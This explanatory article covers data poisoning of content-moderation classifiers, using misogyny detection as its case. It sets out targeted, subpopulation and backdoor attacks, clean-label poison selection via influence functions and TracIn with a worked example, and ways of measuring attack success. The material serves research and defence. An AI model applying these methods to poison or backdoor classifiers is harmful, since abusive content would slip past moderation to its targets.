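# Data Poisoning of Text Classifiers Used in Content Moderation, with a Case Study on Misogyny Detection

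## What is data poisoning of a moderation classifier?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves after training. A moderation classifier is a model that labels or scores comments, for example as misogynistic or not, and a platform uses the result to decide whether to remove, hide or flag them. Platforms train these models on comments that people have already judged, many of them written by the platforms' own users, which gives attackers a way to influence the training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) points out that attackers who can reach this data do not need to break into a system's code or network.

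Data poisoning predates today's language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters, which are fairly similar to moderation classifiers, followed in 2008.

### From comment to decision

Automated moderation used to rely on lists of banned words. According to *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), it moved to trained classifiers because such lists are hard to keep current as language, norms and users' tricks change. A recent example is Reddit's harassment filter, which is built on a large language model and was trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's own tools and staff had removed, according to the Reddit help page quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit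 Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment*. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the company says it now acts on hateful or violent English text less than five seconds after detecting it, which leaves little time for a person to review the text first.

Suppose someone writes under a video that its presenter, being a woman, is too stupid to explain engineering. The classifier cannot work on words directly, so software first turns the comment into numbers. Binns and colleagues did this in a simple way that is easy to follow. They counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, kept at most 10,000 of these as features, and gave more weight to features that are rare across the whole collection (a scheme known as TF-IDF). The comment becomes a long list of numbers, *x*, nearly all of them zero. A logistic regression model then multiplies each number by a learned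 weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the score. Newer classifiers replace the word counts with a list of numbers that a language model produces from the comment, which also reflects word order and context. They then compute the score from these numbers in much the same way.

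A score does nothing until the platform attaches a threshold to it. A platform might remove everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.8 and 0.95 to a human moderator and leave the rest alone. At a score of 0.86, the comment about the presenter would go to a moderator. The documentation of Discourse, a forum program, has real settings of this kind for Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer: one threshold for asking authors, before they post, whether they are sure, and another for flagging a post. (Forums that rely on Perspective will soon need a replacement, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of the service.)

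At any threshold, the classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless comment that it flags, and a false negative is an abusive comment that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. When Binns and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings from only men or only women, the classifiers caught between 42% and 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged roughly 3% of the others. With a catch rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 3%, a classifier given 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic, would catch 450 toxic comments, miss 550 and flag 270 harmless ones.

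False negatives and false positives harm different people. False negatives harm the targets of abuse. If a platform relies on users to report what its filter missed, targets have to see the abuse first, often repeatedly. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* criticizes this approach. False positives harm people whose ordinary speech the model misclassifies as abuse. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that found misclassification harming Black people, trans people, people with mental illness and sex workers, among others. Both kinds of error can drive users away from a forum, either because of what they have to read or because moderators keep deleting what they write.

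### Training and retraining

The classifier's weights come from labelled examples. In the Wikipedia data that Binns and colleagues used, ten paid workers rated each comment on a five-step scale from very toxic to very healthy. The correct label can depend on the dataset, because datasets define sexism, racism and related concepts inconsistently. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) traces differences in the behaviour of trained classifiers to those definitions.

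Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. For a comment with the label "misogynistic" the usual loss is −log p, and for a comment with the label "not misogynistic" it is −log(1 − p). If the classifier gives a misogynistic comment a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives the same comment 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to make the sum over all *n* examples small:

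L(θ) = ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)

where *y* is the label. Every training example contributes one term to this sum, whoever wrote it. An attacker who adds examples adds terms, and the weights that make the longer sum small are in general not the weights that made the original sum small. Everything that follows about poisoning is a variation on this.

Few developers now train a classifier from scratch. They take a general language model, already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes the version in which the pretrained part stays fixed and only a small classifier on top of it changes. With text, developers often let the whole network change. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller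 and more focused than the text used for pretraining, and Hershkovitz argues that this makes them easier to influence. He is writing about chat models, but the point also applies to classifiers.

Classifiers are also retrained after deployment. New insults appear, old ones fall out of use or are taken up by different groups, and a classifier trained on past decisions keeps applying past norms. Binns and colleagues note that a healthy forum sometimes has to forbid what it used to allow, or allow what it used to forbid. Operators therefore update their models, and the updates can be large. An account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes researchers who ran GPT-3-generated text through a later version of Perspective. The headline toxicity figure dropped from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text was the same. Each update on new comments also gives an attacker another chance to insert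 poisoned data. NIST gives an example from industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor data to keep up with gradual drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, and the retrained detector then misses the real attack.

### Poisoning and evasion

The person who wants to insult the presenter and have the comment stay up could simply misspell the insult, or reword the sentence until its score drops below the threshold but human readers still understand it. This is called evasion. It happens after training and doesn't change the model. Warner and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Hosseini and others altered toxic text in this way until a detector rated it non-toxic.

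In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the classifier's training data rather than the abusive comment. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, chose particular misogynistic comments and tried to make a classifier allow them. For each comment, they searched the existing training data for "opponents", which are examples that raise the model's error on that comment according to an influence score. They then added copies or paraphrases of these examples to the training set. The chosen comments contained no special phrase and needed no rewording.

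Warner and colleagues describe data poisoning as contributing large amounts of data with considerable skill. Enneifer and colleagues report that a small fraction of malicious examples can be enough when the attacker targets a single comment. The amount of poisoned data needed depends a good deal on the attacker's goal, so the two descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

### What the attacker wants

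The crudest aim is to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it can make a filter too unreliable to use. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, the researchers wrote spam that also contained many words from legitimate email. The filter came to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. An attacker could do the same to a moderation classifier by posting many abusive comments padded with everyday talk, which would lead it to flag everyday talk. Operators can usually spot such an attack because accuracy and the other standard measures fall sharply.

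A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen comments and leaves the other predictions unchanged. The standard measures are nearly useless for detecting it. In the worked example above, a successful attack on one comment raises the number of misses from 550 to 551.

Subpopulation poisoning targets a whole group of inputs, such as all comments about one politician or in one dialect. NIST reports that these attacks require little knowledge of the model and that larger groups require more poison examples. For text, researchers simply gave the poison examples wrong labels. The classifier then either misses abuse in the targeted group of comments, leaving the people it is aimed at unprotected, or wrongly flags harmless comments in that group for removal.

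A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any text that contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The attacker puts the trigger into the poison examples during training and later into any comments they want to get through, so this is the only kind of poisoning that requires control over both the training data and the later input. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the trigger was a well-known name, and the poisoned model classified obscene and threatening comments as harmless when they contained it. Unlike in a targeted attack, the attacker does not need to decide in advance what to write, and can share the trigger with others. However, the poison examples all contain the trigger, which gives a defender something to search for.

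### Text, labels and clean labels

An attacker can add new examples or alter existing ones, and in both cases can change the text, the label or both. Changing only the labels is called label flipping and is the simplest method. Targeted poisoning is almost trivial for an attacker who controls the labels, since a few examples that resemble the target comment and are labeled "not misogynistic" may be enough. Lowering overall accuracy this way can require flipping a large share of the training labels, and Cinà and colleagues note that random flips can do far less damage than well-chosen ones.

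On most platforms, moderators or paid raters label the comments, rather than the people who write them. This is why researchers pay so much attention to clean-label attacks, in which every poison example carries a label that a human would accept as correct. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* includes poison examples with both correct and incorrect labels. One is a cheerful greeting to a person with the trigger name, labeled "positive", and no reviewer would object to it. Another is a lukewarm film review that repeats the same name many times. It is also labeled "positive", and anyone who reads it can see the error. NIST says that clean-label backdoors typically need more poison examples.

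An attacker can shift an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, but words can't be altered that finely, so readers can see any change. All but one of the targeted clean-label attacks in NIST's list had been tried only on images. Enneifer and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing or paraphrasing whole comments, so the result is still normal text.

In moderation, the line between a clean label and a wrong one is also blurry. Binns and colleagues measured how much raters agreed on toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found 0.47 among women and 0.49 among men. Because honest raters disagree this much, a false label on a borderline comment may not look like sabotage.

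### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the type of model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit text and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the type of model but not its weights. White-box studies are useful because they show the worst case, and a defence that works there should also work against attackers who know less. But their success rates don't show how well an outsider could attack a real platform.

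How much an attacker knows can make a large difference. For attacks that lower overall accuracy, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that attackers often can't have full knowledge, because the test data are proprietary, and that existing attacks that use only the training data are weak and often fail against deep networks.

Cinà and colleagues found that some poisoning attacks only work if the attacker knows beforehand which inputs the model should misclassify. That is a demanding assumption in many settings, but someone who plans to post an abusive comment already knows its wording. Training data are harder to get, because platforms often keep their hate-speech data to themselves, as *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) notes. An outsider would have to rely on public datasets or comments collected from the site. The model's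 outputs are easier to get, since a forum that warns authors before they post also shows them whether their comment crosses the classifier's threshold.

An attacker without access to the platform's model can train a surrogate model on similar data, use it to choose poison examples, and hope that they also work on the real model. Most black-box poisoning attacks work this way, according to Cinà and colleagues. Enneifer and colleagues report that their attack transfers across models, which makes knowing the exact model less important. However, their method picks its poison from existing training comments, so an outsider who cannot see those comments faces a further obstacle.

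## Why can a few training examples change a prediction?

A classifier learns in small steps. At each step, the training procedure takes one labelled comment, or a batch of them, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. This list of rates of change, one for every weight, is the gradient, written ∇ℓ. The procedure then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

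θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(θ_old, z)

Here *z* is a training comment together with its label, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The model uses the same weights to score every comment, so a training step that lowers one comment's score also tends to lower the scores of comments that the model represents with similar numbers. To get an abusive comment through, an attacker can add a similar training example labeled "not misogynistic", which will lower the comment's score.

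### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression classifier uses only three words as features, and its constant *b* is fixed at zero. Its weights are 0.6 for "stupid", 0.4 for "woman" and −0.5 for "unfair". The target comment calls a woman stupid, so its correct label is "abusive". It contains the first two words but not the third, so its features are (1, 1, 0). The weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.73 that the comment is abusive.

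The attacker adds one training comment objecting that it is unfair to call a woman stupid. The comment contains all three words, so its features are (1, 1, 1). Any moderator would label it harmless, which makes it a clean-label poison example. Its weighted sum is 0.5 and its probability is 0.62, so the model currently misclassifies it.

For logistic regression, the gradient is (p − y)x, where *y* is 1 for abusive comments and 0 for harmless ones. For the poison comment, the gradient is 0.62 for each of the three weights, so at a learning rate of 0.5 each weight drops by 0.31. The table shows the model over two training steps on this comment.

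| | Weights | Probability, poison comment | Probability, target comment | Loss, target comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.40, −0.50) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| After step 1 | (0.29, 0.09, −0.81) | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| After step 2 | (0.09, −0.11, −1.01) | 0.26 | 0.496 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the target comment now gets through. This happens because gradient descent spreads the correction over all three words in the poison comment, two of which also appear in the target. Changing only the weight for "unfair", which the target doesn't contain, could have corrected the error without affecting the target.

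Suppose the model also has a weight of 0.8 for a fourth word, "hideous". A comment containing only that word has a probability of 0.69 both before and after the attack, because the poison comment's gradient is zero for that weight. A targeted attack can therefore leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. In real models, the effects are harder to confine to the target. If training could also change *b*, it would fall by 0.31 in the first step and lower the score of every comment, and in a neural network most comments share most of the weights.

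The toy example also leaves out the clean data, which would counteract the poison. Suppose each step includes a clean comment with the words "stupid" and "woman", labelled abusive, and adds its gradient to that of the poison comment. The target's probability then falls to 0.66 after one step, reaches a minimum of about 0.63 after three, and then starts to rise. The weight for "unfair" keeps falling, because that word is the only difference between the two training comments. A real training set may contain many such clean comments, so one poison example will often not be enough to change the prediction.

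### Influence functions

To find the training comments that matter most for a target, one could delete each comment in turn, retrain the model and see how the target's loss changes. With 10,000 comments, that means 10,000 extra training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates how quickly the target's loss would change if one training example counted slightly more in the total:

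I(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(θ̂, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

Here *z* is the training example, *z′* is the target comment with its correct label, and θ̂ is the set of weights at the end of training. The superscript T means that the first gradient is written as a row, which makes the product a single number. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training set. It describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from θ̂. Each of the *n* training examples counts for 1/*n*, so adding another copy of *z* changes the target's loss by about I/*n*, and deleting *z* changes it by about −I/*n*.

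The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the clean data that the toy example left out. If many training comments depend on some combination of weights, changing those weights raises the loss on all of them, so the curvature in that direction is high and H⁻¹ shrinks the estimated influence. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. When few comments depend on a combination, there is little resistance. A target comment with unusual wording should therefore be easier to attack than one that resembles hundreds of correctly labelled comments.

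They tested the effect of leaving out H⁻¹ on a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label counted as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. With it, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. So a training example can raise the loss on a target even if both have the same label.

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to attack a model. They trained only the last layer of an image network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they looked for changes to the training images that were too small to see but would flip the prediction. Changing one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the test images, changing two flipped it for 77%, and changing ten flipped it for all but one.

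This is strong evidence that a few training examples can change a prediction, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Koh and Liang knew the model and all its training data, retrained after each round of changes, and attacked a small training set. They expect attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

### TracIn, proponents and opponents

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measure influence by following the training process itself. Their method, TracIn, starts from the change in the target's loss during one step. If the step is small, the loss changes by roughly the target's gradient multiplied by the movement of the weights. The movement is −η times the gradient of the training example, so the reduction in the target's loss is approximately

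η ∇ℓ(θ, z) · ∇ℓ(θ, z′)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. TracIn adds this up over all the steps that used *z*. Replaying every step would take too long, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = η₁ ∇ℓ(θ₁, z) · ∇ℓ(θ₁, z′) + … + η_k ∇ℓ(θ_k, z) · ∇ℓ(θ_k, z′)

The weights saved at the *k* checkpoints are θ₁ to θ_k, and the learning rates in use at those checkpoints are η₁ to η_k. The formula needs no Hessian, so it takes much less computation for large models.

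Garima and colleagues call *z* a proponent if the result is positive, meaning that training on *z* reduced the loss on the target, and an opponent if the result is negative, meaning that training on *z* raised it. When the target is abusive and correctly labelled, opponents make the model more likely to let it through, which is why Enneifer and colleagues used them as poison.

The sign convention differs between papers. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive value means the loss rises, so opponents have positive scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which deals with language tasks, puts a minus sign in front of the formula, so positive scores mean support for the prediction.

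In the toy model, the target's gradient at the start is (0.73 − 1) × (1, 1, 0), or −0.27 for each of its two words, and the poison comment's gradient is 0.62 for each of its three. With a checkpoint at the starting weights, the TracIn value of the first step is

0.5 × (−0.27 × 0.62 + −0.27 × 0.62 + 0 × 0.62) ≈ −0.17

The negative sign means that the poison comment is an opponent. The predicted rise in the target's loss is 0.17, but the actual rise is 0.21. The estimate is too low because it uses the slope at the start of the step, and the slope gets steeper as the target's probability falls. Smaller steps would narrow the gap. In a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimates for individual steps and the true changes in loss.

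For logistic regression, each TracIn term is the product of the learning rate, the model's error on the training comment (p − y), its error on the target, and the overlap in their words. An attacker therefore gains little from a training comment that the model already classifies confidently and correctly, because the model's error on it is close to zero. Koh and Liang found that ambiguous and mislabelled images were effective to attack, such as one that showed both a dog and a fish. In moderation, the counterpart would be borderline comments on which raters disagree. The target's starting score also matters. To push a comment from a probability of 0.99 to below 0.5, the attacker has to lower its weighted sum by 4.6, compared with 1.0 in the toy example.

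Opponents with correct labels also occur naturally. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia entries into categories and looked at the entry on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister and president, which belongs to the category "office holder". Its three strongest opponents were all entries on artists, and the classifier had put all of them in the right category. One was a Polish poet who was also a politician, another a boy-band singer who went into politics, and the last an Irish musician whose father was a politician. Each had taught the model that political words can appear in an entry about an artist. (The researchers had first removed training examples that the model misclassified, since these have large gradients and show up as opponents of many different entries.)

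### Why similar poison examples add up

When an attacker adds several poison examples, their gradients add up. The combined effect grows with every example if the gradients point the same way, but they partly cancel out if they point in different directions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain how a small poison set can succeed in a much larger clean dataset. The joint effect depends on how often the attack pattern occurs and how much the gradients of the examples containing it reinforce each other. The paper studied pairs of images and text, but gradients add up the same way for comments. Ten paraphrases of a single well-chosen comment should therefore affect a target more than ten unrelated comments that each oppose it slightly.

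How fast does the effect grow? Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives a formula for a simpler kind of model, kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Mathematicians use it as a stand-in for very wide neural networks. If *m* poison examples sit close together and share a label *y*, they change the model's output on a chosen input by

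Δf = k₀ · y · m / (nλ + k_c · m)

where k₀ is the similarity between the chosen input and the cluster, k_c is the similarity of the poison examples to each other, *n* is the size of the training set, and λ is the strength of a penalty that stops the model from fitting individual examples too closely.

While *m* is small, the effect grows in proportion to it. Later it levels off at k₀ · y / k_c, and further copies add almost nothing. For example, suppose *n* is 10,000, λ is 0.001 and k_c is 1, so that nλ is 10. One poison example then has 9% of the maximum effect, ten (0.1% of the training set) have 50%, and ninety have 90%. The toy example shows a similar slowdown. Its second step moves the target's weighted sum less than the first because the model is already less wrong about the poison comment.

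Granziol's proof assumes that the rest of the training data has a negligible effect at the chosen input, so it leaves out most of the counteracting effect of clean comments. The proof covers backdoor attacks with wrong labels, and his experiments used only images. The formula explains why poisoning can have a large effect and why that effect levels off, but we can't use it to calculate how many poisoned comments an attacker would need to change a moderation classifier's prediction.

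Adding clean data doesn't always weaken an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's text when the training examples contain a trigger. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could strengthen this effect. In one experiment, the trait appeared at a rate of 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. This is probably because the model needs examples without the trigger to compare with those that contain it. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, adding more clean data reduced the rate.

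The toy example suggests how this can be consistent with the idea of resistance. Clean comments shifted the correction onto "unfair", the only word that set the poison comment apart. This protected the target, which doesn't contain "unfair", but it would have made the word a more effective trigger in any comment that does.

### How reliable are influence estimates?

The influence-function formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. This holds for logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights, but not for neural networks. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of deleting examples and retraining. Computing the inverse Hessian exactly also takes a lot of computation for large models, as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*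 (2020) notes, so researchers approximate it.

TracIn doesn't need a convex loss, but it has approximations of its own. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), its ideal form unrealistically assumes that the model trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. The checkpoint version also ignores what happens between checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may make the estimates less accurate.

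The scores also change from one training run to the next, which is a more serious problem for an attacker. Training starts from partly random weights and goes through the data in random order, so the same dataset can produce different models. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image networks on about 1,000 handwritten characters and changed only the random starting weights. On the digits 0 and 1, the influence-function scores from two runs had a correlation of 0.02, so they were practically unrelated. Scores from TracIn's checkpoint version had a correlation of 0.78, but the two runs agreed on only 56% of the most influential tenth of the examples. Deleting an example and retraining, supposedly the exact method, gave a correlation of only 0.04.

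Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a neural network, which seems to contradict this, but they continued training from existing weights rather than starting again from new random ones. Influence functions can evidently describe one model fairly well and still be of little use for predicting how the next model trained on the same data will behave. An attacker using a surrogate needs the scores to hold for that next model. Fine-tuning may reduce the problem somewhat, since every run starts from the same pretrained weights, though the order of the data still varies. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found that swapping the positions of two images in the training order was enough to change an image's influence from high to low, depending on whether it came early or late.

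Averaging scores over several models helps with some methods, though not with influence functions. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged TracIn scores over 20 models and compared them with the averages from 20 others, the correlation rose to 0.94 and the overlap in the top tenth to 82%.

Near-identical examples cause a different kind of error in methods that score an example by the effect of deleting it. If the training set contains two near-identical poison comments, deleting one may change nothing, because the other has the same effect. Both would then score near zero, although together they decide the prediction. Garima and colleagues list the handling of such copies as an advantage of TracIn, which scores each copy by the training steps in which the model used it.

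In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that influence should describe how an example changes the distribution of outcomes across training runs, since an example can make outcomes much more varied while hardly changing their average. They also show that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate such changes even when the loss isn't convex, which may explain why they work as well as they do in neural networks. Panda and colleagues give a simple case in which the average is misleading. Deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by a full point but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same.

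A poison example can have a small effect that appears reliably or a large one that usually fails to appear. An attacker who gets only one chance, when the platform next retrains its classifier, would prefer the small effect if it is enough to move the target's score below the threshold. If the platform retrains every month and the poison stays in its data, an effect that appears in one in ten training runs has a 72% chance of appearing at least once within a year, assuming the runs are independent.

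## How is the success of a poisoning attack measured?

Enneifer and colleagues judged their attack by its success rate, the number of poison examples it needed, the classifier's overall performance afterwards and whether the attack transferred to other models. Most poisoning studies use some version of these measures. Each measure leaves out something that matters for moderation, and researchers can badly overstate the success rate if they don't check what would have happened without the poison.

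### Attack success rate

For a targeted attack, the attack success rate is the share of attempted targets that the poisoned model classifies as the attacker wants. If a researcher targets 20 misogynistic comments and the retrained classifier lets 14 through, the rate is 70%. Each target usually needs its own poison examples and training run, which takes a lot of computation, so many studies use few targets. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), which deals with images, averages over ten random pairs of a target and a wrong label, so one extra success raises the rate by ten percentage points.

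For a backdoor attack, researchers add the trigger to many test texts and measure what share the poisoned model misclassifies. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, includes only texts that don't already have the label the attacker wants. Researchers can test a single poisoned model on thousands of texts, which makes the result look precise, but it describes only one trigger and one training run. A rate of 90% in a backdoor study therefore means that one attack worked on nine out of ten texts, whereas in a targeted study it means that nine out of ten attacks worked.

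When a classifier has many labels, researchers often count an attack as successful only if it produces a particular wrong label, such as "bird" for a picture of a plane. A misogyny classifier has only two labels, so every misogynistic post it misses is an error the attacker wants, including posts it would have missed without the poisoning.

### Poison budget

Thirty poison examples in a training set of 6,000 comments are a budget of 0.5%. The attack is somewhat easier if they replace existing comments than if they are added to them, because replacement also removes clean data that would have counteracted the poison. But an attacker who can only post comments can't remove other people's.

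Most papers give the poisoning budget as a share of the training set. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested whether that share is enough to compare attacks on image classifiers. They kept the poison at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Success rates changed with no consistent trend, and one attack looked stronger than another at some sizes but weaker at others.

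For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. If this also held for a moderation classifier, 30 poison examples might work about as well among 600,000 comments (0.005%) as among far fewer. It may not hold for targeted attacks, because a larger dataset probably contains more clean comments that resemble the target, whereas few clean comments contain a backdoor's trigger. Studies should report both the number of poisoned examples and their share.

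Studies should also report success at several budgets, meaning different amounts of poison. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the success rate of a backdoor in a hate-speech classifier rose from 0% with 0.5% poison to 60% with 10% poison, and most of the gain came below 5%. On film reviews, the success rate was close to 100% with just 1% or 2% poison. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) needed a few dozen poison examples to exceed a 90% success rate on a dataset of offensive language. None of these budgets includes the work of finding good poison examples, or the poisoned comments that moderators delete before they reach the training data.

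### Clean performance

Clean performance is the poisoned model's accuracy or F1 score on ordinary test comments. The F1 score combines the share of abusive comments that the classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Hershkovitz writes that effective attacks keep clean performance within about 1% of the original model's.

A targeted attack can easily stay within that limit. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them misogynistic, and the classifier catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 20 others. It is right about 960 comments, so its accuracy is 96.0%. If an attack makes the classifier miss one of those 80, accuracy falls to 95.9% and the F1 score falls from 0.800 to 0.794. Because the test comments are a random sample, the accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, six times the effect of the attack. The target usually won't be in the test set,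 because the attacker hasn't posted it yet, and in that case accuracy may not change at all.

An attack can also change predictions for comments other than its target without changing accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data, and kept the 35 models that performed about as well as a published one. For about 30% of the texts, at least two models disagreed about whether the text was toxic. To find out what else an attack changed, a researcher has to compare predictions comment by comment, especially for comments that resemble the target.

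### Transfer and stealth

To measure transfer, researchers choose or create the poison with one model and train a different one on it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with three image attacks that had success rates of 92%, 88% and 69% under conditions like those in the original papers. Against a network of a different design, all three rates fell below 20%. In their benchmark, the strongest attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the target's pretrained network and 8.5% of the time when the target used a different one. Such tests usually change the model but still let the attacker know the training data, so they can't show how well an outsider who knows neither would do.

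Stealth has no single agreed measure. *BITE* uses four for poisoned text: how natural it reads, how suspicious it looks when mixed with clean examples, how close it stays to the original meaning, and whether the original label still fits. Researchers need to check the label because attacks called "clean-label" sometimes produce examples whose labels no longer fit. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, found a supposedly clean image of a cat that had become unrecognizable. Stealth also depends on how many examples a reader sees together. Thirty paraphrases of one comment may each look natural, but a moderator who sees them in a row will probably become suspicious.

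The effect of an attack also has to last. Hershkovitz notes that an attack with a 95% success rate in the laboratory can fail in practice if the effect disappears when the operator updates the model.

### How much can 20 targets prove?

In the example above, 30 poison examples among 6,000 comments flipped 14 targets out of 20. How far could the true success rate be from 70%? The Wilson interval is a standard way to answer this for small samples:

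(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate (0.7), *n* is the number of targets (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for the attack's true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. With 70 successes out of 100, it would be 60% to 78%. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment for this reason, while the papers they re-examined had used as few as ten.

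The interval says nothing about why the targets flipped. Suppose the researcher retrains the classifier on the clean data with a new random seed, and 4 of the 14 comments get through again. Only 10 flips can then count as the work of the poison, which is 50% of the 20 targets. (If the researcher instead excludes the four unstable comments from the start, the rate is 10 out of 16, or 63%. Both figures are legitimate as long as the paper states which one it uses.)

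Four out of 20 is plausible, since 20% of the misogynistic or misandrist statements in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues received conflicting decisions. That figure counts every statement on which at least two of the models disagreed, so a single retraining would usually reveal fewer. For the same reason, one clean retraining isn't enough. If the clean classifier misses a comment in 30% of training runs, one retraining has a 70% chance of not revealing this, but ten have only a 3% chance. It's better to train several clean and several poisoned models and compare how often each target gets through. A comment missed in eight of ten poisoned runs and three of ten clean ones has become 50 percentage points more likely to get through.

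### Controls

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that a success rate can mislead unless it is compared with the rate on a model trained on clean data. They examined backdoors in which the attacker rewrites whole texts in a style, such as that of poetry or the Bible, that serves as the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset, texts rewritten in poetic style had a success rate of 90.04% against a poisoned model, and the same texts had a success rate of 88.55% against a clean one. The poison therefore contributed about 1.5 percentage points, and the rest was evasion.

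Shen and colleagues give two reasons for such results. Rewritten texts can be so unlike the training data that any model classifies them poorly, and rewriting sometimes changes the meaning enough to make the attacker's label correct. They propose reporting the difference between the success rates with the poisoned and clean models. This difference was large for an attack that used fixed words as triggers on a dataset of offensive language, which had a success rate of 100% with the poisoned model and 8% with the clean one.

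Researchers can't take this baseline from another study. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, the backdoor that had a success rate of 0 with 0.5% poison also used a style as its trigger on hate speech, so its clean baseline was presumably close to zero. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned language models, makes a proper comparison. Its 32 poisoned training runs had an average success rate of 51%, compared with 0.25% for 32 matching runs on clean data.

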